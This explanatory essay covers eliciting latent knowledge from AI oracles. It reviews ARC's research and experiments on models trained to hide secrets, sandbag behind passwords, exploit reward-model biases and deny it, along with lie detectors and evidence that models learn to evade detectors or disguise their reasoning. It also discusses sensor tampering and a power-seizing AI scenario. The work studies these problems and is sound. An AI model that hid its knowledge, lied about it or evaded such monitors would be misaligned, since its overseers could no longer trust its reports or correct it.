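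Sam Marks proposed that a reporter's answers should not change abruptly when the world changes slightly. In a series of thefts, for example, the robber might put a false picture in front of the camera a little faster each time. The human simulator answers "stolen" until the switch is quick enough to fall between two frames, then suddenly answers "safe", while the direct translator's answers barely change. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence hardly changes the stored text but reverses its meaning, so even an honest reporter's answers could jump.

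ARC found that most of the entries explored ideas it had already considered. Many people arrived at the same ideas independently, which is some evidence that ARC had not missed an easy fix.

### Why oracle plans are especially exposed

A human simulator and a direct translator can disagree on questions that people cannot answer or check, which are also the questions most worth asking an oracle. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. When the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to find, the model might report the fault or predict that the engineer would approve the code. In the second case, the engineer would mistake a copy of their own opinion for independent confirmation.

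A human simulator could still be a useful Research Assistant for questions that a laboratory can test, but it would be much more dangerous as a Pivotal Tool. If its users asked about hidden flaws in an untested design, it would report only the flaws they could have found themselves.

An oracle could become a human simulator without any wish to deceive, or any goals at all, because training rewarded the answers that people believed. It could also pass the usual checks, including the cross-questioning that Evans and colleagues suggested and the MASK benchmark, because it can take all of its answers from one consistent picture of what a person would believe.

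None of this shows that today's models are human simulators. Christiano and colleagues described two ways people hope to avoid the problem. Some expect models trained on easy questions to answer hard ones honestly in practice. Others would use only weaker systems, on work that people can divide into pieces they understand, until those systems help find a better method. An oracle plan that took the second approach would have to postpone many of the questions that made the oracle attractive.

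### ARC's theory after the prize

The Alignment Research Center's later work looks at why a model gets its results. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault example and considers how to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay in the vault from a prediction that someone will tamper with the cameras. In ordinary cases, the cameras show a diamond because there is one. If developers had an explanation of those cases, they might be able to flag any case in which the cameras showed a diamond for some other reason.

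The explanations, which people would not need to understand, would resemble the informal arguments that mathematicians find convincing without a proof. For example, a short argument from probability persuaded many mathematicians that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. ARC hopes that every surprising fact about a computation has such an explanation, not much longer than a statement of the fact, and that a computer could search for these explanations while a model trains.

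David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left with serious doubts about the plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025), he points out that some facts about a model have no explanation inside it. For example, the language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. Researchers explaining the model have to accept that as a brute fact, but if they also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, they could miss a model that is only pretending.

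Matolcsi also worried that a search for explanations could use up its budget rediscovering, say, Newton's theory, if the model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but hasn't connected the two. Explanations in terms of goals raise a problem even closer to ELK. "A competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the video equally well whether the AI is guarding the diamond or tampering with the cameras.

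ARC answers some of this in a 2026 reply posted below Matolcsi's essay. It now aims to explain everything about a model's own computation and to accept facts without explanation only when they are about the outside data. It would also prefer those facts to be simple, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC now hopes for one explanation of the whole model, with roughly as many parameters as the model has, and no longer plans to choose which behaviours deserve an explanation.

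The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from 2026, describes the current plan. It aims to use analysis of a model's internal numbers to estimate how often the model will fail catastrophically, instead of running it many times and counting failures. If a failure happens on one input in a billion, a test with a million random inputs has about a 99.9% chance of missing it.

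The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that for any type of network, some method of analysis can do at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple type, and it has opened a public contest to improve on its methods. Trained networks are harder to analyze because training builds structure into them. ARC plans to record that structure as it forms, since in principle it could be impossible to work out how a finished network works by any practical analysis.

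Anomaly detection, the part of the programme closest to ELK, has advanced least. According to the same account, it is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. This matters for oracles because estimating how often an oracle gives false answers requires a way to define a false answer, and there is none yet for questions that people cannot check.

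Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, sees another way explanations could help. If developers understood why a model's answers were right during training, they might predict when the answers would stop being right, for example because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the plan as resting on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for neural networks is practical, to which he gives less than even odds. He estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

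## How well current methods get models to report what they know

While ARC looks for a method that would work on any model, other researchers test methods on existing models. A typical experiment starts with a model that knows something but does not report it, and measures how often a method gets the model to do so.

### Looking for truth inside a model

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer passes to the next. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict, for example, whether a statement in the text is true. Researchers usually train probes on labelled examples, so a probe, like a reporter, can learn the labellers' mistakes. In 2022 Collin Burns and three colleagues proposed a way to find truth without labels.

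Their method writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". A probe gives the two versions probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋ of being true, and training minimises

(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one version is true. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to both. The formula uses no human judgement, which made the method attractive to people working on ELK.

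Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that the formula has no term for truth either. Suppose half the questions end with one irrelevant word and half with another. A probe could give probability 1 to every "yes" that follows the first word and every "no" that follows the second, and 0 to everything else. Its loss would be zero, but it would have learned nothing about truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can do equally well by tracking any yes-or-no feature, and in their experiments the method sometimes tracked irrelevant words or the opinion of a character in the text. Whether a well-informed person would believe an answer is also a yes-or-no feature, so a method like this could produce a human simulator.

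In work from 2023–24, Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues deliberately built models whose answers would differ from what they knew. They trained the models to make systematic mistakes only when a certain name appeared in the prompt. The same models answered correctly without the name, so there was good reason to think the models could work out the truth. Probes could often recover the right answer from the activations even when a model gave the wrong one. Much later work uses the same approach.

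### Models that hide what they know

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The first hints at a secret word, the second obeys an instruction hidden in an encoded string, and the third answers as though it knows the user's gender, which affects its advice on subjects such as health. To check that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers tested them on tasks that required the secret. The models did about as well as ordinary models given the secret in the prompt.

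A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret. Methods that use only a model's outputs worked best. When the researchers wrote the start of the audited model's reply (prefilling) or had it continue the user's side of the conversation, the auditor guessed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Methods that read activations also helped, but less, partly because a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret, which leaves little in the activations to find. No method did well on the secret word.

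How researchers train a secret into a model can also make a method look better than it is. In an earlier draft of the same study, the training data for two kinds of model contained no ordinary conversation. These models' activations were so strongly biased towards the secret that tools for reading activations seemed unrealistically effective on the secret word.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) avoided this problem by studying dishonesty that researchers had not planted. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refuse to answer or state falsehoods, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge. The researchers wrote 90 questions and used an uncensored model to compile more than 1,500 facts that good answers might mention.

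The most successful methods were training a model on unrelated examples of honesty, showing it a series of truthful answers first, and having it continue plain text outside the usual chat format. In the smaller of the two main models, honesty training raised the share of facts the model revealed over ten attempts per question from 26% to 73%. None of the training examples covered the censored subjects, so the model must already have known the facts. The two methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

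No method removed every falsehood, and some may have worked by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest. For example, training on ordinary chat data also made answers more truthful, as did filling the prompt with earlier conversations unrelated to truth.

### Training a model to own up

The broadest comparison so far comes from Anthropic. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did not let any method use labels or other help that required understanding the test questions, a restriction that suits the ELK problem. They tested Claude models in five settings. In one, a model solves certain maths problems properly only if the prompt contains a password. In another, it answers a multiple-choice question wrongly when the user seems to intend harm. The other three involve an encrypted instruction, a hidden goal and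 questions from MASK.

The best single method was training on general examples of honesty, such as a car-repair assistant admitting that its instructions told it to play down dangerous faults. This raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised the average to 65%, and the rate reached about 80% or more in three settings. The hardest case was the model with the hidden goal, which answered honestly only 36% of the time after honesty training. Probes did so badly in early tests that the researchers dropped them, and adjusting a model's activations directly to make it more honest was less effective than training.

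OpenAI has trained models to write a "confession" after they finish a task. A separate reward for the confession depends only on honesty, so admitting a fault does not lower the model's reward for the task. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach rarely missed misbehaviour. However, a grader still has to decide whether a confession is honest, and may miss the same faults that people miss.

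Dietz and colleagues separated the two more strictly. They trained an "honest persona" into a small set of additional weights that developers can switch on and off. The main model answers with these weights off, then developers switch them on and the persona reviews the answer with access to the model's internal state. The persona can't affect how the main model behaves, so developers can make it as suspicious as they like.

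The main test used a version of Meta's Llama that had learned to exploit fictional biases in its reward system, such as a preference for answers that mention the populations of countries. Further training had taught the model never to admit to using these biases.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| An ordinary Llama reading the same answers | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
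| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The ordinary Llama is the most informative comparison. A persona that had only learned to give an outside reader's conclusions should have scored about as well as an outside reader. The difference of almost 24 points is therefore evidence that the persona used knowledge the reader lacked. The training data may have helped, because the model that wrote the example reviews had seen information an outsider would not have.

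The result is weaker because Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of several wordings of the request for a review. In tests on other models, the persona was also poor at spotting made-up statistics unless its training had covered them. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, in which case it has no knowledge to report.

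Other researchers have trained decoders, separate models that put activations into words. A decoder is perhaps the closest practical equivalent of a direct translator, but people can check its translations only where they have another way of knowing what a model represents. In a March 2026 post, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda and a colleague found current decoders hard to use.

A model may learn to satisfy its evaluator. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) respond to this possibility by telling the model during training how reliable its evaluator is, then telling it in use that the evaluator is very good. In one experiment, the model judged whether a user's one-digit sums were correct. It earned 1 point for correcting a wrong sum and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing with it, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. When the researchers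 later described the evaluator as not suggestible at all, the model agreed with 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions. But three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted writing. Describing the slant during training raised a measure of even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the original model's 82.0%. Neither experiment involved knowledge that people lacked. With a harder question, a model might respond to the description of a very good evaluator by imagining a very careful person, which is the failure described in one of ARC's counterexamples.

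### Detecting lies

A lie detector tries to identify a model's false statements without changing the model. Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Models are surprisingly good at detecting their own lies. When Wang and colleagues showed models their own statements and asked whether these contained falsehoods, the average AUROC was 0.82. Honesty training and a prompt raised it to 0.88. Casademunt and colleagues found that censored models could judge their own answers nearly as well as an uncensored model could. This is probably because nobody had trained these models to defend their lies in other contexts. Dietz and colleagues learned nothing from plain questioning of the Llama model they tested, because its training had covered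 such questions.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested detectors on models that consistently deny what they know. They trained 13 models with hidden habits, such as doing badly on maths questions in English but not in other languages. The models mention the habit in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies. To check that the models weren't just repeating a learned phrase, the researchers gave some of them new tasks that drew on the hidden belief indirectly. For example, they asked a model that supposedly believed the user was a woman to translate a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. On these tasks, the two groups of models trained to hold beliefs about the user's gender behaved as intended 60% and 78% of the time.

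Cooney and colleagues compared lie detectors, including two kinds of probe and a classifier that uses only the probabilities a model gives to "yes" and "no". The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly classified as honest, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | What it reads | Lies the prompt asked for | Lies from training |
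|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up probe | Activations as the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" to 50 irrelevant questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, another model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the lies from training. The comparison favors this detector because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. It would probably do worse on a model that had learned not to reveal its lies in its reasoning.

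Lie detection seems to improve as models become more capable, at least for prompted lies, which are the easier kind. Across 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on the more capable ones. But even this evidence should be read with caution. Cooney and colleagues also repeated an earlier study in which a probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary answers. After they corrected a mistake in how the study's code set the threshold, the probe caught 73.2%.

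Training detectors on more examples has not solved the problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings and trained models from Google's Gemma family to recognise their own lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but levelled off at 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability did well on another, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise particular situations rather than lying in general. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98–0.99 without this training when the researchers simply asked it.

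About a quarter of the labels in this study changed when another model reviewed them with fuller information. Smith and Chughtai (2025) had argued that researchers often cannot tell whether a model is lying. A model may produce a falsehood by reflex, without planning to mislead, and a prompt may change what it believes. If a model playing a company spokesperson blames a recall on faulty packaging, it may be lying, or it may represent the claim as true within the role. A lie detector trained on wrong labels learns to detect something other than lying.

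### Training against a detector

A reliable lie detector would be even more useful if developers could reward a model for avoiding the lies the detector catches, but the model may learn to evade detection instead. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that the outcome depends on how developers train the model. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from their organisation, FAR.AI, honesty is more likely when the detector catches most lies, when the model trains on existing answers rather than ones it writes as it learns, and when there is a strong penalty for drifting away from the original model.

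FAR.AI's follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), tried the idea on models with up to 405 billion parameters. A probe examines pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. The answers it flags go to an expert, and the rest go to a cheaper labeller who can be fooled. The researchers simulated both labellers by giving each answer a score *r*. A truthful answer scored 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. The chance that a labeller preferred the lie was then

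e^*r*(lie) / (e^*r*(lie) + e^*r*(truth)),

or about 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. A second model learned these preferences and supplied the reward for training. Missed lies therefore pushed the model towards deception, while caught ones pushed it towards honesty.

With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of the smallest model's answers after training were deceptive and undetected, compared with 14% of the largest model's. The decline is encouraging because larger models could have become better at exploiting the detector's gaps. The 14% rate is still high, although the test questions did give the model something to hide. Rejecting every flagged answer worked about as well as paying an expert to review it.

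The detector was less practical when its training examples differed from the material it had to judge. In one such test on Qwen models, a detector set to catch 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. If 100 of 10,000 answers were lies, it would catch 90 of them and falsely flag more than 2,970 truthful answers, or more than 33 for every lie caught.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used the detector only to help label the data, and never put its score directly into the reward. Other studies they review suggest that this matters, because models can learn to evade a monitor of their activations when training optimises against it directly, and penalising written plans to cheat can teach a model to disguise its reasoning. Putting a deception probe in the reward can have the same effect, though a strong enough limit on drift from the original model, or a heavy enough penalty from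 the probe, prevented it. *The Deception Problem* (2026), a FAR.AI newsletter, also warns that models learn to evade such detectors. Wang and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues did not test whether their methods would still work if models were trained against them.

### Planted secrets and unknown facts

All of these experiments need researchers to know the correct answers, either because they planted the secret or because they could look up the truth. ELK, however, is about things that a model knows and no person does.

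Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in building better tests. To show that a model is lying, researchers must first show that it believes something else, which already requires a form of lie detection. They can therefore study only models whose beliefs show in at least some situations. When Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing test models, they found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One version of the gender model from Cywiński and colleagues was supposed to believe the user was a woman, but on new tasks it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

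Success on these tests is also limited evidence because researchers already know the answers. Informed people know what happened in Tiananmen Square, so a human simulator based on an informed person would pass the censorship test as easily as a direct translator. The result from Dietz and colleagues is stronger evidence because an outside reader could not have known about the fictional biases. But people invented those biases and described them in ordinary language, so the model did not have to translate its own concepts into human ones, which ARC expects to be a hard part of the problem. Wang and colleagues kept their methods from using the answers, but they still needed the answers to see which method worked best. Developers with a real oracle could not make that comparison on the questions that matter most, because they would not have the answers.

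Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that detectors can add useful evidence to an audit alongside other tools. The strong hope is that detectors can support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is at least a 95% chance that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider this well out of reach for current methods. Detectors that fulfill the weak hope might be enough for a Research Assistant, but a Pivotal Tool would need something closer to the strong one.

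## The argument that honest answers can replace value alignment

Suppose developers had achieved narrow elicitation, so that a powerful AI answered clear, familiar questions honestly. The developers would still have to give the AI something to aim for, and nobody knows how to write down what people value. Christiano and colleagues argued that nobody may need to, because honest answers to quite ordinary questions could define a goal that is safe to give even to a very capable AI. Their argument has roughly four premises:

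1. Narrow elicitation can tell people whether they are really safe in a predicted future.
2. People who know this can judge which near-future version of themselves to trust with further decisions.
3. Those successors can make the same judgement in turn, so people today can leave the hard questions of value to them.
4. An AI guided in this way can keep up with AIs that pursue other goals.

If all four assumptions hold, honest answers could largely replace value alignment. Christiano and colleagues presented the argument as a rough sketch and left many details for later.

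Asking the AI directly how good a plan's consequences would be goes beyond a narrow question, because the answer might depend on whether some alien form of life matters morally. People may not yet have the concepts to decide that. The sketch therefore has people judge only what happens to them over the next day or so.

### How delegation produces a goal

Suppose an AI is deciding whether to lock its owner's door tonight. It predicts the outcome of each choice, including a version of the owner as they would be tomorrow. The owner asks the AI what happened to each version. If one missed a meal and the other ate normally, the owner will probably prefer to hand decisions to the one who ate.

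In the full procedure, the owner chooses a delegate, H₁, from everyone they could delegate to in all the worlds the AI is considering. H₁ then chooses H₂ from the same set of worlds, H₂ chooses H₃, and so on. Since H₁ does not exist yet, the AI has to predict what H₁ would ask and choose. After very many steps, the procedure reaches a final delegate, Hlimit, and the AI takes the action it predicts Hlimit would like best.

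This gives every possible action a score, which is all that a goal requires. The owner never has to describe a good future, because each delegate judges only the next step, and later delegates have had more time to learn and think. A delegate does not have to be a later self. Someone about to die might choose a friend, and someone who thinks a machine would decide more wisely could choose the machine.

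The real procedure would be more complicated. Because the future is uncertain, each delegate would have to choose a probability distribution over successors. Christiano and colleagues left open how to combine the successors' opinions. Delegates would also rate the worlds they find themselves in.

The result is a goal for an AI agent that includes the honest predictor as one part. Users of a plain oracle could apply the same scores when choosing which of its plans to carry out. Developers who want an agent face a further problem, because training on a good score does not guarantee that the agent will pursue what the score measures. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in the video game CoinRun, but it learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin usually was. Christiano and colleagues accept that their agent might also behave well in training and seek power afterwards.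 They expect the techniques that solve ELK to help, since both problems involve favouring an honest system over another with the same training score.

### Whether narrow questions reveal real safety

The obvious explanation for a predicted video of healthy people going about their day is that the people are healthy and the camera works. But the camera might be pointing at a recording, the people might be actors, or tiny computers might be controlling their neurons. In each of these cases, the scene looks normal only because someone has worked to make it look that way. Narrow elicitation has to distinguish the obvious explanation from all the others, but it doesn't have to describe the trick. An answer such as "something you don't understand caused this" would be enough warning.

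Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a chair. If someone replaces a chair with an identical one, people might argue about whether it is still the same chair, especially if it was replaced one small piece at a time. But it would be plainly false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

They also have a good reason for setting ambiguous cases aside. If it has become unclear whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong, so an AI can avoid plans that lead to such cases.

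In 2022 Adam Shimi, working with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, described two cases in which even a perfect direct translator might give the wrong answer to a straightforward question. Both cases use the earlier example of the vault and its diamond.

In the "Matrix" case, a plan permanently tampers with every sensor so that the sensors show exactly what they would have shown if the AI had done nothing. The predictor then no longer needs the real diamond's location to predict the sensors, so an efficient predictor might stop tracking it and use the same part of its model for the diamond on the false display. When the owner asks whether the diamond is in the vault, the model contains only one diamond, and the translator answers "yes". The owner could still discover the problem by asking whether anyone had tampered with the sensors, because the predictor had to model the tampering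 before it could stop tracking the real diamond.

In the "Child AI" case, the plan creates another AI that is more capable than the predictor. The predictor can't predict what that AI will do, but it can predict that the sensors will keep looking normal, much as an amateur facing a chess champion can predict the result without predicting the moves. So the model may not contain an answer even to the question about tampering. The owner would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that *could* tamper with the sensors. Shimi worried that there might be many more such cases, each requiring a less obvious question.

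One reply is that an AI cannot exploit what it does not know. If the predictor has lost track of the diamond, it cannot be using the diamond's location in a secret plan to steal it. This is convincing when a single system makes the plans and answers the questions. But a separate planner may know things that the predictor doesn't. Similarly, a student who copies an essay knows where it came from, while a teacher who sees only the essay may not. Developers could let the reporter read the planner's internal calculations too. Shimi agreed that the two cases would then no longer be convincing, but pointed out that ARC's statement of the problem did not require this access.

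The reply also does not fully cover the Child AI case, because the new AI could do harm that the first AI did not foresee. Owners would need the first AI to apply the same safety methods to anything it builds, or to reject plans whose results it cannot predict.

A different objection concerns the concepts in the questions. ELK avoids teaching an AI what people value by training it on value-neutral questions, such as whether a diamond is on its pedestal. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that this cannot work in sufficiently strange situations, because people revise their concepts when they meet something new, and their revisions depend on values that the training questions deliberately leave out.

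The discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* includes an example in which robotic surgery turns every molecule in a pet dog's body into its mirror image. The dog would seem healthy, but it would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth. Nobody would mind if the same thing happened to a diamond. An AI apparently has to know what people want from dogs and from diamonds to know that mirror-imaging matters for one and not the other.

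*Implications of automated ontology identification* also tries to prove that the worry is justified. Suppose a method could take any set of easy cases, never wrongly answer "yes", and always get at least one new case right. Its users could add the new case to the easy set and run the method again, and might continue until it had answered every case, however strange. It is hard to see how a small set of value-neutral questions could be enough to answer all the others. But the paper does not derive a formal contradiction, and critics replied that the method could stop once it had answered the unambiguous cases and answer "ambiguous" to everything else.

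That reply fits the purpose of narrow elicitation, since an AI looking for a safe plan can reject any plan that gets the answer "ambiguous". But it assumes that the AI can recognise when a case has become ambiguous. The dog example is less of a problem than it first appears, because the owner only has to think of asking "Will the dog be alive in two months?", which is a narrow question with a clear answer.

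### Whether people can tell which later self to trust

A person can tell whether tomorrow's version of themselves has eaten and is unhurt, but would find it much harder to tell whether someone has subtly changed what that version wants.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who only wants there to be more paperclips. Five years after watching it, a person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Nothing looks wrong at any point. The delegation procedure defers to people's later selves about what is good, so it would count this outcome as a success, and the AI would have no reason to warn anyone about the advertisement.

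Narrow elicitation does not solve this, because it cannot distinguish a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand from ordinary chance. The remedy that Christiano and colleagues propose relies on manipulation being rare unless someone aims for it. Before watching anything, the person would have been equally happy to see any of a large number of advertisements. The AI can therefore consider what the person would have concluded after each one and average the results:

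score of an outcome = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*,

where *uᵢ* is the rating that the person would give the outcome after watching advertisement *i*. Suppose there are 1,000 advertisements. After 999 of them, the person would give a world full of paperclips 5 out of 100, and after the marketer's choice they would give it 100. The average is about 5.1, so the AI would try to prevent that world without anyone having to work out how the advertisement changes minds.

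This idea is ingenious, but the average can also favour the wrong conclusion. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, people stay sane over the long run only in the kind of air they evolved to breathe. If most other mixtures would slowly damage their judgement without obvious symptoms, most of the imagined later selves would hold damaged opinions, and the sane ones would look like the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let some arguments override the average, such as that one situation most resembles the conditions people are adapted to. The AI then has to recognise which differences from those conditions are likely to matter.

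The manipulation might also come from the AI itself. If an AI's job is to increase someone's savings, making that person content with very little may be easier than earning money in a competitive market. To remove this incentive, the proposal separates the people who judge a future from the people who live in it. A version of the saver whom the plan has not influenced would judge it, using the AI's honest account of what the plan leads to. This works only if that version's preferences are close enough to those of the people affected, and Christiano and colleagues list this requirement among the serious complications.

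### Small errors in a long chain

Each delegate has to choose the next one well, and small mistakes could build up. If people handed over once a day and each handover had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going seriously wrong, the chance of getting through ten years without a serious mistake would be less than 3%. Such mistakes would matter less if later delegates could notice and correct them, and would matter most if they damaged the judgement needed to notice them.

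Christiano and colleagues reply that people already live with this risk. They compare the process to a bucket brigade, a line of people passing buckets from hand to hand to put out a fire. People's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow, and they have never become wiser any other way. With AI, they could still grow slowly and cautiously.

The comparison with ordinary life holds for the length of the chain but not entirely for how each link is chosen, because nobody searches thousands of possible tomorrows for the self they would trust most. Such a search may pick out people who seem trustworthy for the wrong reasons. Christiano and colleagues call this danger "adverse selection" in a footnote, and suggest that a person might sometimes do better to delegate to a range of successors than to a single favourite.

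The chain also depends on questions about events that will mostly never happen. Finding out what H₁ thinks requires the AI to answer a question like "What would I say next week if you did A₁ now and A₂ later?" The remedy for the paperclip advertisement also requires the AI to consider what an opponent *might* have done. Christiano and colleagues thought it fairly plausible that such counterfactual questions would remain an open problem even after someone had solved narrow elicitation. Their main reason for hope was that any AI that plans far ahead must already consider such possibilities, at least implicitly.

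Honesty offers limited protection here because an AI may sincerely predict what a delegate fifty steps away would say and still be badly wrong, and people cannot check predictions about weeks that never happen. In most situations, though, the AI may not need a detailed prediction. It can be fairly confident that future people will want to be alive and in control, whatever else they come to value, and this rules out most of the plans safety researchers fear.

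### The cost of waiting

An AI guided by delegation spends most of its effort keeping people safe and gaining resources they can use later, while it waits for them to decide what they want. This approach works only if the AI doesn't fall too far behind AIs that already have fixed goals.

Christiano and colleagues explain how this approach might keep up with an imaginary AI called Cakey. Suppose the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI is to reward it for making delicious cakes, rated from 1 to 10. Cakey, trained this way, eventually seizes power and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever. Developers would like Cakey's knowledge without its goal. They could search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistance bake equally good cakes, and use a solution to ELK to translate any part that people can't understand. The person could then use the same knowledge to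 score possible futures through delegation, and developers could train a new AI on those scores.

The new AI would also need to gain influence as effectively as its rivals. Christiano has called this the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that an AI working for people can use any strategy that an AI with another goal uses to gain power, and can keep what it gains until people decide how to use it. If the assumption holds and people controlled 99% of the world's resources at the start, they could expect to keep about 99%.

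The assumption can fail in several ways, some of which Christiano has discussed. People want to enjoy their resources as well as invest them. If people held 99% of all resources and invested only a tenth of them, while a rival invested all of the other 1%, the rival's share of the total investment would be about 9%. People also need food and clean air, so a rival that needs neither can threaten them with an engineered plague, and they cannot make the same threat in return. Some opportunities may pass before anyone finishes thinking. For example, people may have to agree on how to divide resources in space before a competitor takes them.

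Waiting is also morally risky. In the meantime, the AI would do what Christiano and colleagues call the basics, according to people's current moral views. If those views contain a serious error, for example about how to treat animals, the victims would suffer for longer. A cautious person may well accept this to avoid an irreversible mistake, but that choice is itself a value judgement.

### Whether an oracle needs goals before anyone asks a question

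Delegation assumes that people have an honest system to question, so Yudkowsky's objection that answering questions already requires optimisation towards some target applies here too. In 2008 Yudkowsky warned that an AI whose goal was to answer questions might fill the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions. A rule to leave the rest of the world alone does not help much, because even a spinning hard disk slightly moves nearby objects. Yudkowsky also asked whether an oracle would care enough about the consequences of an answer to warn people that they were about to lose something they valued.

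One reply is that a machine can do a job without having the job as a goal. A kettle boils water because that is all it can do, and a search engine does a far more complicated job without forming plans. Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" aims at a system of this kind. The comparison gets weaker as the system becomes more capable, because a more capable system might choose what to investigate next or rewrite its own code, which a kettle doesn't do.

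A stronger reply is that an oracle needs a target, but the target doesn't have to be human values. Developers can train a predictor for accuracy alone, and people then supply the values through the questions they ask. Someone must still specify the target safely, and a badly specified one could be disastrous. But Armstrong and colleagues thought that even informative accuracy would be easier to specify than human values in full.

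The objection that an oracle may not volunteer warnings is harder to dismiss. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined two rooms, one containing an oracle and the other a team of scientists, that give the same answers to the same questions. The commenter argued that the oracle's room is therefore no more dangerous than the scientists' room, and that responsibility lies with whoever uses the answers. Another commenter asked what would happen if the oracle designed a protein that met the request but had the side effect of destroying the world. People trust scientists partly because scientists would not want that to happen. If an oracle has no such concern, its users have to ask about side effects themselves.

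### The judgements that people still have to make

Delegation would let people use powerful AI without first settling what the far future should be like. They would not need to rank every possible society, decide which unfamiliar beings matter morally or give an AI a final ethical theory.

People would still have to make many smaller judgements. Suppose a religious person must choose between a later self who has kept their faith and one who has lost it after years of honest reading. The AI can truthfully describe what each later self read and whom they met, but no narrow question settles whether the change is growth or damage, because that is a question of value. The person's answer also determines which successor makes the next choice. People would have to make similar judgements when deciding which futures are equally acceptable, or whether an unusual condition should override the average.

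Honest answers also do not settle whose judgements count. In the discussion of *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, one participant pointed out that people want much the same thing from an oracle whoever they are. They do all want accuracy, but they may ask very different questions, and another participant replied, "Whose questions would be safe to answer?" Christiano and colleagues describe delegation for one person and expect it to work in much the same way for a group. But a group would first have to agree on how to choose its delegates, and an honest prediction of what each member would say does not determine how much weight each member should get.

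The argument therefore gives good reason to think that honest answers could replace a complete written account of human values, if an AI can also answer the counterfactual questions and people can safely wait. It gives less reason to think that honesty is all an oracle plan needs, because Christiano and colleagues explicitly assume that the people in the chain are basically reasonable, which an honest oracle can't guarantee.

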